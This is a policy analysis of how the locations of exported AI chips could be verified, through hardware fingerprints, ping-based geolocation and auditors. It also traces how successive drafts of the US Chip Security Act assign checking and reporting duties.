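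Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between any two chips of the same model, so a given part of one chip may respond slightly faster than the same part of another. A program can measure many of these differences and combine them into a pattern. Someone records the pattern once, at enrolment, when they are sure which chip they are measuring, and compares later measurements with it. Engineers call a feature used in this way a physically unclonable function, because nobody can deliberately make a second chip with the same pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists it alongside a private key as a possible basis for a chip's identity.

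As early as 2015, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen searched ordinary PC parts for usable fingerprints and found them in Nvidia's graphics chips, though not in several other components (*Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*). *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes a method for fingerprinting chips through a web browser. When its developers swapped the processors of two identical computers, the fingerprints moved with the processors, so the method was recognising the chip rather than another part of the machine.

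### Twenty-four rented H200s

Tee and Happel proposed fingerprints because they reasonably worried about stolen keys. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who broke Nvidia's confidential-computing protections at low cost, and notes that Nvidia does not claim they withstand advanced physical attacks.

Tee and Happel make a chip's processing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number each unit reads shows its place in the order. Small differences in the hardware affect that order, which serves as the chip's fingerprint.

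If the fingerprint never changed, the deployer could record it, move the chip and keep sending the recording. The program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, that determines which units race and how long each one waits, so every seed gives a different fingerprint. Before the chip is sold, someone runs the program with many seeds and stores the results. Later, a landmark server sends one of those seeds that it has not used before and compares the resulting fingerprint with the stored one.

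The researchers rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of each set of ten as the enrolment record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Fingerprints from the same chip occasionally varied a lot, so the researchers also tried taking two runs and keeping the better match, which raised the rate to 100%.

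The "up to 100%" figure therefore applies to checks that use two runs each to identify one of 24 chips. The 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%, which would allow 15 mistakes in 1,000 checks even under the same conditions. The test was also easier than an auditor's job because it only required finding the closest match among 24 known chips, and even a chip that nobody has enrolled has a closest match. To catch a substitute, an auditor would need a cut-off for how far a fingerprint can be from the known ones before the chip counts as unknown. The fingerprints of different chips were mostly far enough apart to make this look possible, but the published rates do not measure how well it would work.

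#### Three seconds is a long time

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark would have to subtract from the response time, as it would with a slow signature. A deployer who sped up the program by 1%, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds. The round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen takes about 25 milliseconds, so the deployer could move the chip to China without its replies arriving any later.

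Faster fingerprinting would make it harder to hide a chip's move. *DRAWNAPART* describes a prototype, also based on a race between processing units, that took 150 milliseconds and recognised 98% of a small group of identical Intel computers. At that speed, saving 1% of the time would hide a move of only about 150 km. Nobody seems to have shown that this works on an H200.

The other obvious solution is to identify the chip with a slow test and then time a quick ping, as in IAPS's design. But ensuring that the same chip responds to both requires the designer's firmware. Without it, the deployer could have the chip in Shenzhen respond to the slow test and a computer in Kuala Lumpur respond to the ping.

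Tee and Happel also list security as an open problem. Their method fails if someone can model a chip well enough to predict its answers, and finding out whether anyone can would take repeated attempts to break it. They developed the program largely by trial and error because the designer keeps the chip's inner workings secret, and they say that knowing them would greatly help.

### A certificate for a rented chip

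*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers a customer who rents a chip and cannot inspect the machine. The provider might have supplied a different chip from the one advertised, or might be running the chip in another country. The customer can run ordinary programs on the chip but cannot access its firmware or Nvidia's attestation.

The program measures how long each processing unit takes to fetch data from different parts of the chip's memory. The delays vary because some routes across the chip are longer than others, and the program records them as a map. It puts a summary of the map, a description of the hardware and the results of some network timings into a small file called the topology certificate. The file includes hashes, short codes that would no longer match if someone altered the data. A verifier can check the file on an ordinary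 computer.

They tried this on five rented chips. The map of one, an RTX 5090, barely changed during six hours at full load. The delays also revealed what kind of chip was running. A V100's memory behaves as a single block, an H200's is split in two, and a B200 shows an extra delay of about 15 billionths of a second whenever data crosses between its two pieces of silicon. An auditor could use this to catch a data centre that had sold its B200s and replaced them with older chips.

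Recognising an individual chip is harder, and the evidence for it is weaker. The program told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but they were different products with different numbers of processing units. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) compared two chips of the same model. Their average delays were almost equal, but their maps differed enough for a classifier to separate them every time. The researchers acknowledge that a test on two chips cannot show how well the method would work on thousands. Part of the difference may come from which processing units Nvidia has switched off. If that were the main cause, many chips in a large fleet would be hard to tell apart, because each L40 has two of its 144 units switched off and there are only 10,296 possible pairs.

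#### Where the chip was

To locate the chips, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes at published positions. They placed the V100 within 270 km of its declared site using 167 probes. They placed the B200 within 44 km of its site using 168, after discarding one probe whose reply was impossibly fast for its registered position. The B200 estimate was more accurate mainly because a probe was close by. Measurements from the nearest probe limited the B200's distance from it to 79 km, compared with 298 km for the V100.

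These are good results for landmarks that nobody had to build, and an outside auditor could reproduce them. But an error of 270 km is nearly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore. The discarded probe also shows that the registered positions of borrowed landmarks can be wrong.

In both tests, the timings ruled out all 11 "decoys", which were cities other than the one where the chip was. In an earlier test with 30 landmarks, the decoys included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, which are easy to rule out for a machine in Bulgaria, but the timings could not exclude Reykjavik. No one in these tests was trying to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

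A dishonest provider could hide a chip's location because the landmarks timed connections to the server and not to the chip. A server in Kuala Lumpur could answer the landmarks promptly while sending the fingerprint program to a chip in Shenzhen. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint solves this, since a stand-in machine could not reproduce the enrolled chip's map. But here the enrolled chip itself would produce the map, and the fingerprint would reveal the distance only if the landmarks timed it. The hashes would not expose the deception, because they show only that nobody edited the results afterwards, and both sets of results would be genuine. The map is also meant to look the same each time, so a provider that had recorded it might be able to send it again.

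The researchers say that the method gives weaker guarantees than proposals based on keys inside the chip, that a host can refuse to run the program or cut the power, and that the certificate is for "cooperative hosts". Monfared and colleagues also measure chips without trusting the designer, by timing how fast a chip solves set problems. They call their results heuristic indicators rather than proofs.

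An auditor might still learn something useful by checking a provider without its knowledge. The auditor could rent a few chips from a neocloud under an ordinary customer's name, run the program and see whether the chips' model and rough location match what the neocloud has told BIS. This would test only chips that are up for rent, which would not include a smuggler's missing chips.

### Fingerprints and keys compared

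| | Designer's key | Hardware fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The designer | Whoever enrolled the chip and keeps the records |
| Who enrols the chip | The designer, during manufacturing | Anyone who has the chip and can run programs on it |
| Ageing | The key does not change | Little known beyond a few hours on recent Nvidia chips |
| Errors | A working chip's signature is either valid or not | 1.2% for single runs in the test of 24 H200s |
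| Scale | One certificate per chip | Many stored measurements per chip |
| After a compromise | The designer withdraws the certificate | The record-keeper needs new measurements |

An outsider who identifies chips with the designer's keys depends on the designer at nearly every step. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes what a checker confirms about a chip's certificates, including that they belong to Nvidia's certificate system and that Nvidia has not revoked them. With fingerprints, the outsider instead has to trust whoever enrolled the chips. If a reseller did it, it could enrol 800 real chips and 200 cheap ones under the serial numbers of chips it planned to sell to China. The topology test might expose the cheap ones. But if the reseller used genuine chips of the same model from another shipment, the fingerprints would not reveal that the serial numbers were wrong, because only the designer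 knows which chip left the factory under which number.

Ageing is the least settled question. Enrolment before sale is only useful if a chip gives the same fingerprint after a flight to Malaysia, many restarts and several years of heavy use, and Tee and Happel say that this still needs testing. In the browser experiments, the accuracy of *DRAWNAPART* on one group of ten identical computers was 93% at best, but fell to about 50% after the machines restarted. Some machines kept the same fingerprint, while others had a new one after each restart. A browser update also lowered accuracy, from about 90% to 60%. A program running directly on an H200 may do much better than one measuring ordinary computers through a browser, but it would also have to work after driver updates.

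The same work shows that small tests can mislead. The method picked out the right machine 95.8% of the time among ten identical computers with Nvidia graphics. In a study of volunteers' computers, which covered 2,550 devices in all, it was right only 5% to 9% of the time when it had only a few earlier samples from each device. That was still about a hundred times better than guessing. Location checks would be easier in one way, because the registry lists which chip should be replying, so the auditor has to compare the answer with only one record.

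Enrolment would take a lot of machine time. A landmark that checked each chip weekly for five years and never reused a seed would need 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, that is about an hour and 40 minutes per chip, or 1.7 million chip-hours for a million chips. Daily checks would need nearly 12 hours per chip. Someone could fit this into factory testing, but an auditor enrolling chips in a customer's data hall would take expensive machines out of service.

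#### When an identity leaks

A stolen key is a serious problem, but Nvidia can revoke it. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports whether a chip's certificate is good, revoked or unknown. The sample response is valid for one day, so a landmark that checks regularly could stop accepting a stolen key soon after Nvidia revokes it. The chip's honest owner would then need another way to identify it.

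Fingerprints have no secret key to steal, but the stored answers to future seeds, unlike a chip's certificate, must stay secret because anyone who obtained them could reply without the chip. If they leaked, the record-keeper would have to discard them and measure the chip again. That probably means another visit, since measuring it remotely would mean assuming that the right chip was replying. New seeds would not help if someone learned to predict the answers, so Tee and Happel would develop several different fingerprinting programs and keep some in reserve.

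### Whether the designer has to run the system

An auditor doesn't need the designer's keys if the deployer is honest. The auditor could enrol the deployer's chips during a visit, then check them remotely with public landmarks, and produce decent evidence that the same chips were still in roughly the same place. This might be worth doing for A100s, which lack the attestation that newer chips have. But the system exists mainly to catch dishonest deployers, and an honest deployer's inventory log would be accurate anyway.

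The designer's keys and firmware are still much stronger against a dishonest deployer, because they make the chip itself respond quickly and tie it to the serial number on the licence. This is a reason to require the designer to provide them, but not to have it run the landmarks or judge the results. An auditor may also need the designer's permission, since Nvidia requires a commercial licence to offer its attestation software within a paid service. BIS would have to ensure that Nvidia could not use those licence terms to choose its own auditors.

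Fingerprints would be most useful as a check on the keys. Suppose a server builder fingerprints all 1,000 chips for Malaysia before they leave, and an auditor later visits the 800 in the data hall. If each chip gives a valid signature and a matching fingerprint, the auditor does not have to rely on Nvidia alone. A chip that signs correctly but has the wrong fingerprint might be using a stolen key. At the error rate in the H200 test, about ten of the 800 would fail their first run even though nothing was wrong with them, and the auditor could clear most of them by running the program again.

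## The Chip Security Act: a duty on the exporter

No American law yet requires Nvidia to adapt its keys and firmware for location checks, or requires anyone else to run the checks. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips have gone, and in early December 2026 it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025 as H.R. 3447. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate a week earlier as S. 1705.

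Descriptions of the bill differ on whom it would bind. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, says it would require "advanced chip manufacturers" to add technical measures against smuggling. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of a later version, says BIS would place the requirement on exporters. Nvidia is both manufacturer and exporter when it ships its own chips abroad, but not when a distributor exports servers that another company built around those chips.

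### The first version

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) identifies the products it covers by their export control classification numbers, the codes BIS uses to decide which goods need a licence. The main codes are 3A090, for advanced chips such as the H100, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every covered product before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country.

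The bill requires the product to have location verification but does not name the company that must add it, so the requirement would first affect the company that wants to export the product. An exporter that also designs the chip could write the firmware itself, but a distributor would have to get it from Nvidia, and the bill does not require Nvidia to supply it. Nvidia would probably do so anyway, because otherwise nobody could lawfully export its chips.

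Chips already abroad would need location verification only when they next changed hands or crossed a border. The 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported could therefore have stayed in Malaysia without verification.

The reporting duty applies to anyone with "a license or other authorization" to export, re-export or transfer a covered product. They must promptly tell BIS if they obtain "credible information" that the product is somewhere other than the place named in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it.

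The bill doesn't define "credible information". A quick, authenticated reply from a chip to a landmark server in Hong Kong would surely qualify, as would a customer's email admitting to a resale. If 200 chips failed to respond for two weeks, that probably wouldn't qualify, because it wouldn't show where they were. The licence holder has to report only what it learns, and the bill doesn't say it must receive the results of the location checks. A company that preferred not to know could let someone else keep the results, though BIS's ban on self-blinding might catch a blatant attempt.

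### How the text changed

The House's July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* doubled the deadline to a year and let companies satisfy the requirement in other ways. Products no longer had to be "outfitted with" a security mechanism but only "secured by" one, and the draft listed four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the user's approved site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for
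- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence

Two of these need no cryptography. An audit could be an in-person inspection, which is useful for chips such as the A100 that cannot attest, but less useful against a customer who prepares for the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a customer could move incriminating goods before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

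Certification suits a company like Google or Microsoft that runs its own data centres abroad. Under the draft, the certifying company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips and operate them. A server builder that has sold its machines can't meet that condition, even if it is based in California. Certification lets American deployers avoid the pings, but it offers little to a distributor selling to a Malaysian cloud provider.

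The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a further revision on 26 March 2026. News reports differ on the vote count, but the official action line, reproduced in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, records 42–0, as does Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits the administration's technical assistance and feedback from industry. Representative John Moolenaar says there that the bill implements location verification, although Commerce could choose audits instead.

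The committee's version required a mechanism to establish only whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", whereas the earlier version had required the chip's location. A later version defines such a destination as a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce names. The change suits ping-based checks much better, because they can often rule out China but cannot confirm the exact building a chip is in.

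The committee also changed what triggers a report. Under the 2025 texts, a company had to report only once it had credible information that something was wrong. According to the passages that Rehman quotes, the committee's version required Commerce's final rule to make a report mandatory whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A chip that stopped replying would therefore eventually have to be reported.

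Huizenga softened that provision in June 2026, when he offered the bill as an amendment to the House's defence bill. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement. Commerce would first recommend a set of mechanisms to Congress and would then have to impose its requirement only to the extent consistent with those recommendations. Commerce could therefore largely decide how demanding the requirement would be.

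| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism checks | Location | Location | Illegal diversion to a destination of concern | Illegal diversion to a destination of concern |
| Who must report | Anyone with an export licence or other authorization | Anyone with an export licence or other authorization | Left to Commerce's rule | Left to Commerce's rule |
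| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The same failure, if Commerce decides to require reports |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |

The June amendment also narrows the list of products to those designed or marketed for data centres, and leaves out ordinary processors and network switches. If the president signed it on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by mid-July 2027, propose rules by mid-September and issue a final rule by 20 December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Commerce could act before these deadlines, as Rehman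 urges.

### Its place in the defence bill

Neither chamber has passed the Chip Security Act as a standalone bill. Its sponsors have instead tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga's first attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* of August 2025, did not become law.

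The second attempt has gone further. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks, reported in July 2026 that senior senators planned to add the act and two related bills to their version. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

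The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December. It includes all three chip bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As of 9 December, the Chip Security Act was still a proposal, though likely to pass, and its negotiated wording may differ from Huizenga's June amendment.

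### When the exporter did not design the chip

Under the 2025 texts, a distributor that holds the export licence must report, and the designer and server builder need not unless they hold an authorization of their own. The advantage is that BIS already knows the distributor's name and can refuse its next application. But the distributor may have no way of checking where the chips are.

The June amendment leaves the question to Commerce. It directs the department to ask the public how to clarify "the categories of persons subject to this requirement", and it allows different mechanisms for different regions and parties. For example, Commerce could require the designer to provide ping-based checks for chips in Malaysia and accept an American cloud company's certification for chips in Japan. It could also make the exporter solely responsible.

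The act exempts companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's, but not fabricators that also design the chips. This suggests that the drafters expected designers to do at least some of the work. The exemption doesn't settle whether a designer would have to report a missing chip that another company had exported.

The act would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs for that record from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. The 2025 texts allowed such demands only of companies with an export licence or other authorization. The wider power would let BIS ask Nvidia for serial numbers, a server builder for delivery records and a reseller for the buyer's name.

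That could produce most of a chip registry, but the record is optional, so Commerce would have to choose to build it. The power to demand information is also weaker than a duty to report. If BIS never asked Nvidia about 200 chips that weren't reporting their location, this part of the amendment would not require Nvidia to disclose them.

#### After a resale abroad

The requirement to secure the chip would still apply after a resale, because it covers anyone who re-exports the chip or transfers it within a foreign country. A reseller that moved servers from Malaysia to Thailand would need a working mechanism on them, just as the original exporter did. Shipping them without one would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the law that authorizes the existing controls, but BIS would still have trouble collecting a penalty if the reseller were a shell company.

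Nothing in the 2025 texts ends the original licence holder's duty to report when it sells the chips. A distributor that learned two years later that servers it had sold were in Shenzhen would still have to tell BIS. But each resale makes the distributor less likely to find out, and the texts do not require buyers to keep it informed.

The same reporting duty would apply to a reseller that obtained its own re-export licence, but not to one that smuggled the chips without a licence, because the duty covers only companies with some form of authorization. Exempting smugglers from reporting makes little practical difference, since they would already be breaking the law, but the duty would still fall mainly on companies that had asked for permission.

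The June amendment would let Commerce decide whether the duty passes to another company when a chip is sold. Commerce could require each seller to name the next responsible company and to remain responsible until that company accepted the duty. Or it could hold the first exporter responsible throughout, which would give American exporters a strong reason to put location checks in their sales contracts.

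Both arrangements would miss chips that are supposed to stay in the United States, because the amendment exempts them. Straw purchasers like those alleged in the Texas case could exploit this exemption. Even if Nvidia shipped the same firmware to everyone, no one would have to run the checks on chips at an American address or report that they had disappeared.

### The thousand chips under each version

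Suppose the distributor holds the licence for the 1,000 chips bound for Malaysia, and the designer runs the landmark servers. The 800 chips in the data centre reply promptly, but the other 200 have never replied.

Under the May 2025 bill, the distributor, not the designer, must report because it held the export licence. However, the distributor cannot see when chips send no location data, although the designer can. If the designer shared its results, the distributor would have to decide whether they were credible information that the chips were in the wrong place. A cautious lawyer might advise reporting after three months without data, but the distributor could argue that the servers were still in their crates.

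If the designer had exported the chips itself, it would have the keys, the results and the duty to report. The gap in the 2025 texts is therefore largest for indirect sales, which are how chips are usually smuggled.

The committee's March version would do better. No mechanism could confirm that the 200 chips had stayed out of China, so once the time for checks and repairs ran out, someone would have to report them, even if BIS had no proof of where they were. Under the June amendment, that duty would exist only if Commerce included it in its final rule.

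Suppose the provider sold the 25 servers to another Malaysian company, which installed them across town. Under the May 2025 bill, a distributor that learned of this would have to report it, because the servers were neither at the approved site nor with the approved user. Under the June amendment, the 200 chips could pass every check, since their quick replies would show they were not in China. The sale might still have needed a licence under the November rule. BIS would learn of the sale only if it compared the chips' owners with its own record, or if the servers later went to China and stopped replying.

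With this change, BIS would miss some unauthorized moves within Malaysia but would receive fewer reports about harmless ones. That is a reasonable tradeoff because BIS will have few people to read the reports. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to create work for ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. If a million chips produced 1,000 false alarms a week, each of the ten would have to clear 100 a week while also writing rules and processing licence applications.

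### Objections and replies

#### The technology is not ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade body for American chip companies, has questioned whether location verification is feasible. Foster, who designed chips when he was a physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology. Rehman suspects that pressure from the association lengthened the bill's deadlines.

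Events have mostly supported Foster. Researchers have gotten an H100 to respond to a landmark server, and Nvidia has built a location tool that it now requires foreign neoclouds to use. It is difficult for the industry to argue that location verification is impossible when its largest company already does a version of it. The bill also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and under the June amendment it does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location verification.

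The industry has a better argument about its smaller companies. If Commerce required pings only from exporters, a distributor would have a legal duty it could not meet without help from Nvidia and the data centre. Commerce could avoid this by requiring designers to provide the firmware.

The word "feasible" could also weaken the rule. Fleet Intelligence cannot yet attest an H100, so a company might argue that attesting one was not feasible when the act passed, even if Nvidia could write the firmware in six months. Commerce would have to decide whether "feasible" covers only existing tools or also those a designer could readily build.

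#### Back doors and new security holes

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to bypass a system's normal protections) in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer argued that back doors or kill switches would help hackers.

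The bill's first version gave this objection some basis. It required Commerce to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, which could include disabling them. The June amendment drops that study and says nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a set area) or anything else that would hinder the chip.

This protection limits only what the act tells Commerce to do, and the amendment preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The June text also loosens the wording on security. The July 2025 draft ruled out reading the act as an order to "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, which the June text changes to "meaningfully undermine".

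A ping-based check doesn't need a back door, because the chip only has to sign a random number or answer with a temporary secret. The firmware that does this could still contain a bug, and a bug installed on a million chips would be serious. Outside testing, published source code and keeping the location function separate from customers' work would all reduce the risk. Audits would avoid this risk, but they give weaker evidence between visits.

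None of this is likely to satisfy the Chinese government. The act covers exports to every foreign country, so an H200 sold legally to a customer in Shanghai would need a location check too. That customer would have the most reason to distrust an American check, regardless of what was in its source code.

#### Privacy

The pings reveal little about customers, but the act's optional record could reveal more because it would list the current user of every exported chip. If "user" meant the company that operates the data centre, the record would resemble a licence file. If the term included everyone who rented a chip from a cloud provider, the record would expose the provider's customer list and might change by the hour.

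The amendment does not settle which meaning applies. It requires the proposed rules to address countries whose laws protect personal data or require it to stay within their borders, and to include a request for public comment on how companies should share information securely. Commerce could resolve most of the objection by recording only the operator and leaving tenants to be covered by the due diligence that the November rule already requires.

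#### Lost sales

The technology industry has opposed all three chip bills, according to the July news item that Senator Jim Banks reposted. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving such provisions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. A foreign buyer might prefer a competitor's chips if American ones came with inspections, paperwork and a connection to a landmark server. The Chinese government has also denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

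The sponsors argue in the May 2025 text that chip security mechanisms could allow looser controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June amendment, Commerce would recommend such changes but would not have to make them. A country like Malaysia would have more reason to cooperate if secured chips came with quicker licences.

For now, lost sales look like a small risk, because demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply and a free program is a minor burden for buyers who pay tens of thousands of dollars per chip. The risk could grow if foreign chips became good and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's. The amendment therefore requires Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year and allows it to waive the act's requirements.

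To use the waiver, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and that its existing export powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance.

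## A certified third party: the CSET and auditor proposals

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act in roughly its June form, the Commerce Department will have a year to decide who must check where exported chips are and who must report missing ones. CSET proposes splitting this work. An independent company certified by BIS would measure the chips' locations, and a single body would report chips found outside their intended locations.

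### Why CSET chose pings and inspections

CSET compared methods of locating a chip on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, a good method gives a result that an outsider can confirm, locates the chip correctly, resists cheating and is practical to use repeatedly.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET and Tavenner interview Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report. His team considered physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and geolocation (including satellite positioning and pings). Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

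Avellar and Grunewald think more highly of mail-in inspections. They propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. Avellar and Grunewald rate these inspections highly effective because a chip that arrives in time was probably in the country when BIS asked for it.

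CSET's stricter judgement seems safer. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a cooperative buyer in China could return the few chips BIS asked for and keep the rest. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier to make this harder. Embassy staff would also have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". It simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with inspections, and in every one, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar. CSET also expects pings to scale better, which makes sense because one landmark server can time many more chips at little extra cost, while inspectors have more sites to visit as companies build more data centres.

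CSET expects location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the Chip Security Act, similarly argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that moving the act through the defence bill is inhibiting debate.

Pings cannot track a chip in transit or confirm which building it is in, and the leads they produce are of little use unless someone investigates them. Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling location checks would deter. The current amount of smuggling is also uncertain. His interviewer cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, well above Epoch AI's figure.

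### Who reports and who measures

CSET's proposal would allow BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties to be responsible for reporting. If the designers were responsible, Nvidia and AMD would presumably each report on their own chips. The responsible party would stay the same no matter how many times a chip changed hands, so a distributor, a reseller and a cloud provider could no longer each assume that another was tracking it.

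CSET recommends starting with a testing period in which each responsible body chooses its own method. BIS could later require the method that worked best or leave the choice open. Feldgoise would accept any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means pings or physical inspections.

The certified company would run the landmark servers and the reporting servers, which presumably collect the results. Nvidia could then be responsible for reporting missing chips without controlling the measurements, but it could still delay a report unless the company sent the results to BIS and Nvidia at the same time.

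### The designer's conflict of interest

A designer that runs the landmark servers makes its money from the companies it checks. If it reports a diversion, BIS may blacklist the customer and end the sales, which totaled billions of dollars in Megaspeed's case. The designer also earns money from chips that are later diverted, so it may sell fewer chips if smuggling becomes harder.

Staff who know how much a customer spends might favour it without meaning to hide anything. They have to decide how long a chip can go without replying, how many failed pings to put down to network trouble, and whether to believe a customer who says the chips are still in unopened crates. If they sincerely give the customer the benefit of the doubt each time, 200 missing chips could go unreported for a year.

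The conflict is weaker while demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell to someone else if it drops a suspect customer. If supply caught up with demand, each lost customer would mean lost revenue, and the conflict would grow. A permanent system would have to work in both conditions.

Bad publicity seems to have some effect on Nvidia, since it announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement a week after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed. Nvidia could argue that its reputation gives it enough reason to be honest. But much of the damaging information about Megaspeed came from officials and journalists. If Nvidia ran the only landmark servers, it would largely control what outsiders could learn from them.

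Legal liability might work better, but the knowledge standard currently protects a company that has seen no evidence of a violation. BIS could instead require a report on any chip that had not replied for 60 days, whatever the explanation, and fine a company that did not report on time. The fine would have to be large compared with the sales at stake. BIS would also need to prove that the designer's servers had recorded the chip's failure to reply.

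Audits could supply that proof if the auditor could trust the records. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to audits of export compliance, and advises auditors to consider the incentives or pressures on the people supplying the information. A designer's own logs would be weak evidence if its staff could edit them, but much better if each landmark server signed its measurements and immediately sent a copy to BIS. The designer would then have given up most of its control over the results, though, and it would be simpler to let an independent company run the servers.

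### Keeping the chip registry accurate

An independent operator also needs an accurate chip registry. The designer can create the first entry for each chip, but someone has to update it whenever the chip is sold, moved or scrapped, and a smuggler will not report those changes truthfully.

CNAS has suggested that sellers voluntarily verify customers' addresses, forbid resale in their contracts and regularly audit distributors' sales data, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). A resale ban would keep the registry simple, but it would hurt honest owners who want to sell old chips when they upgrade. Requiring them to report a sale would be less harmful.

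A better safeguard would be to have both buyer and seller confirm each sale. The seller would enter the buyer and the new site, and would remain responsible for the chips until the buyer accepted them and they replied from near that site. This would give the seller a reason to make sure the buyer completed the entry. It would work less well for sales across town, so audits and occasional visits would have to catch those.

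Broken chips are another weak point, because a dishonest owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. At the replacement rate in the American supercomputing study, a fleet of a million chips would lose roughly 4,500 a year. If a site with 1,000 chips wrote off 200, BIS would notice, but it might not question ten. BIS could require the owner to return each broken chip to the designer, or show it to an inspector, before closing the entry.

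Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS run the registry and use it to find contradictions between companies' reports. Ideally, the registry would include re-exports from third countries, but they warn that some resellers and governments may not cooperate. Pings can partly make up for a lack of cooperation, because registered chips that a reseller secretly shipped to China would stop replying promptly to the landmark server in Malaysia.

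BIS is an obvious candidate to keep the registry because it has the licence files and does not sell chips, but its record-keeping has been poor. In May, an audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that BIS had not ensured it had complete data on its end-use checks, which are visits to see whether buyers are using goods as promised. BIS kept some of the documents in scattered places where they could be lost, and inspectors had not submitted evidence to their supervisors for review. Salehi (2026) reports in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* that a second audit, in June, found that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

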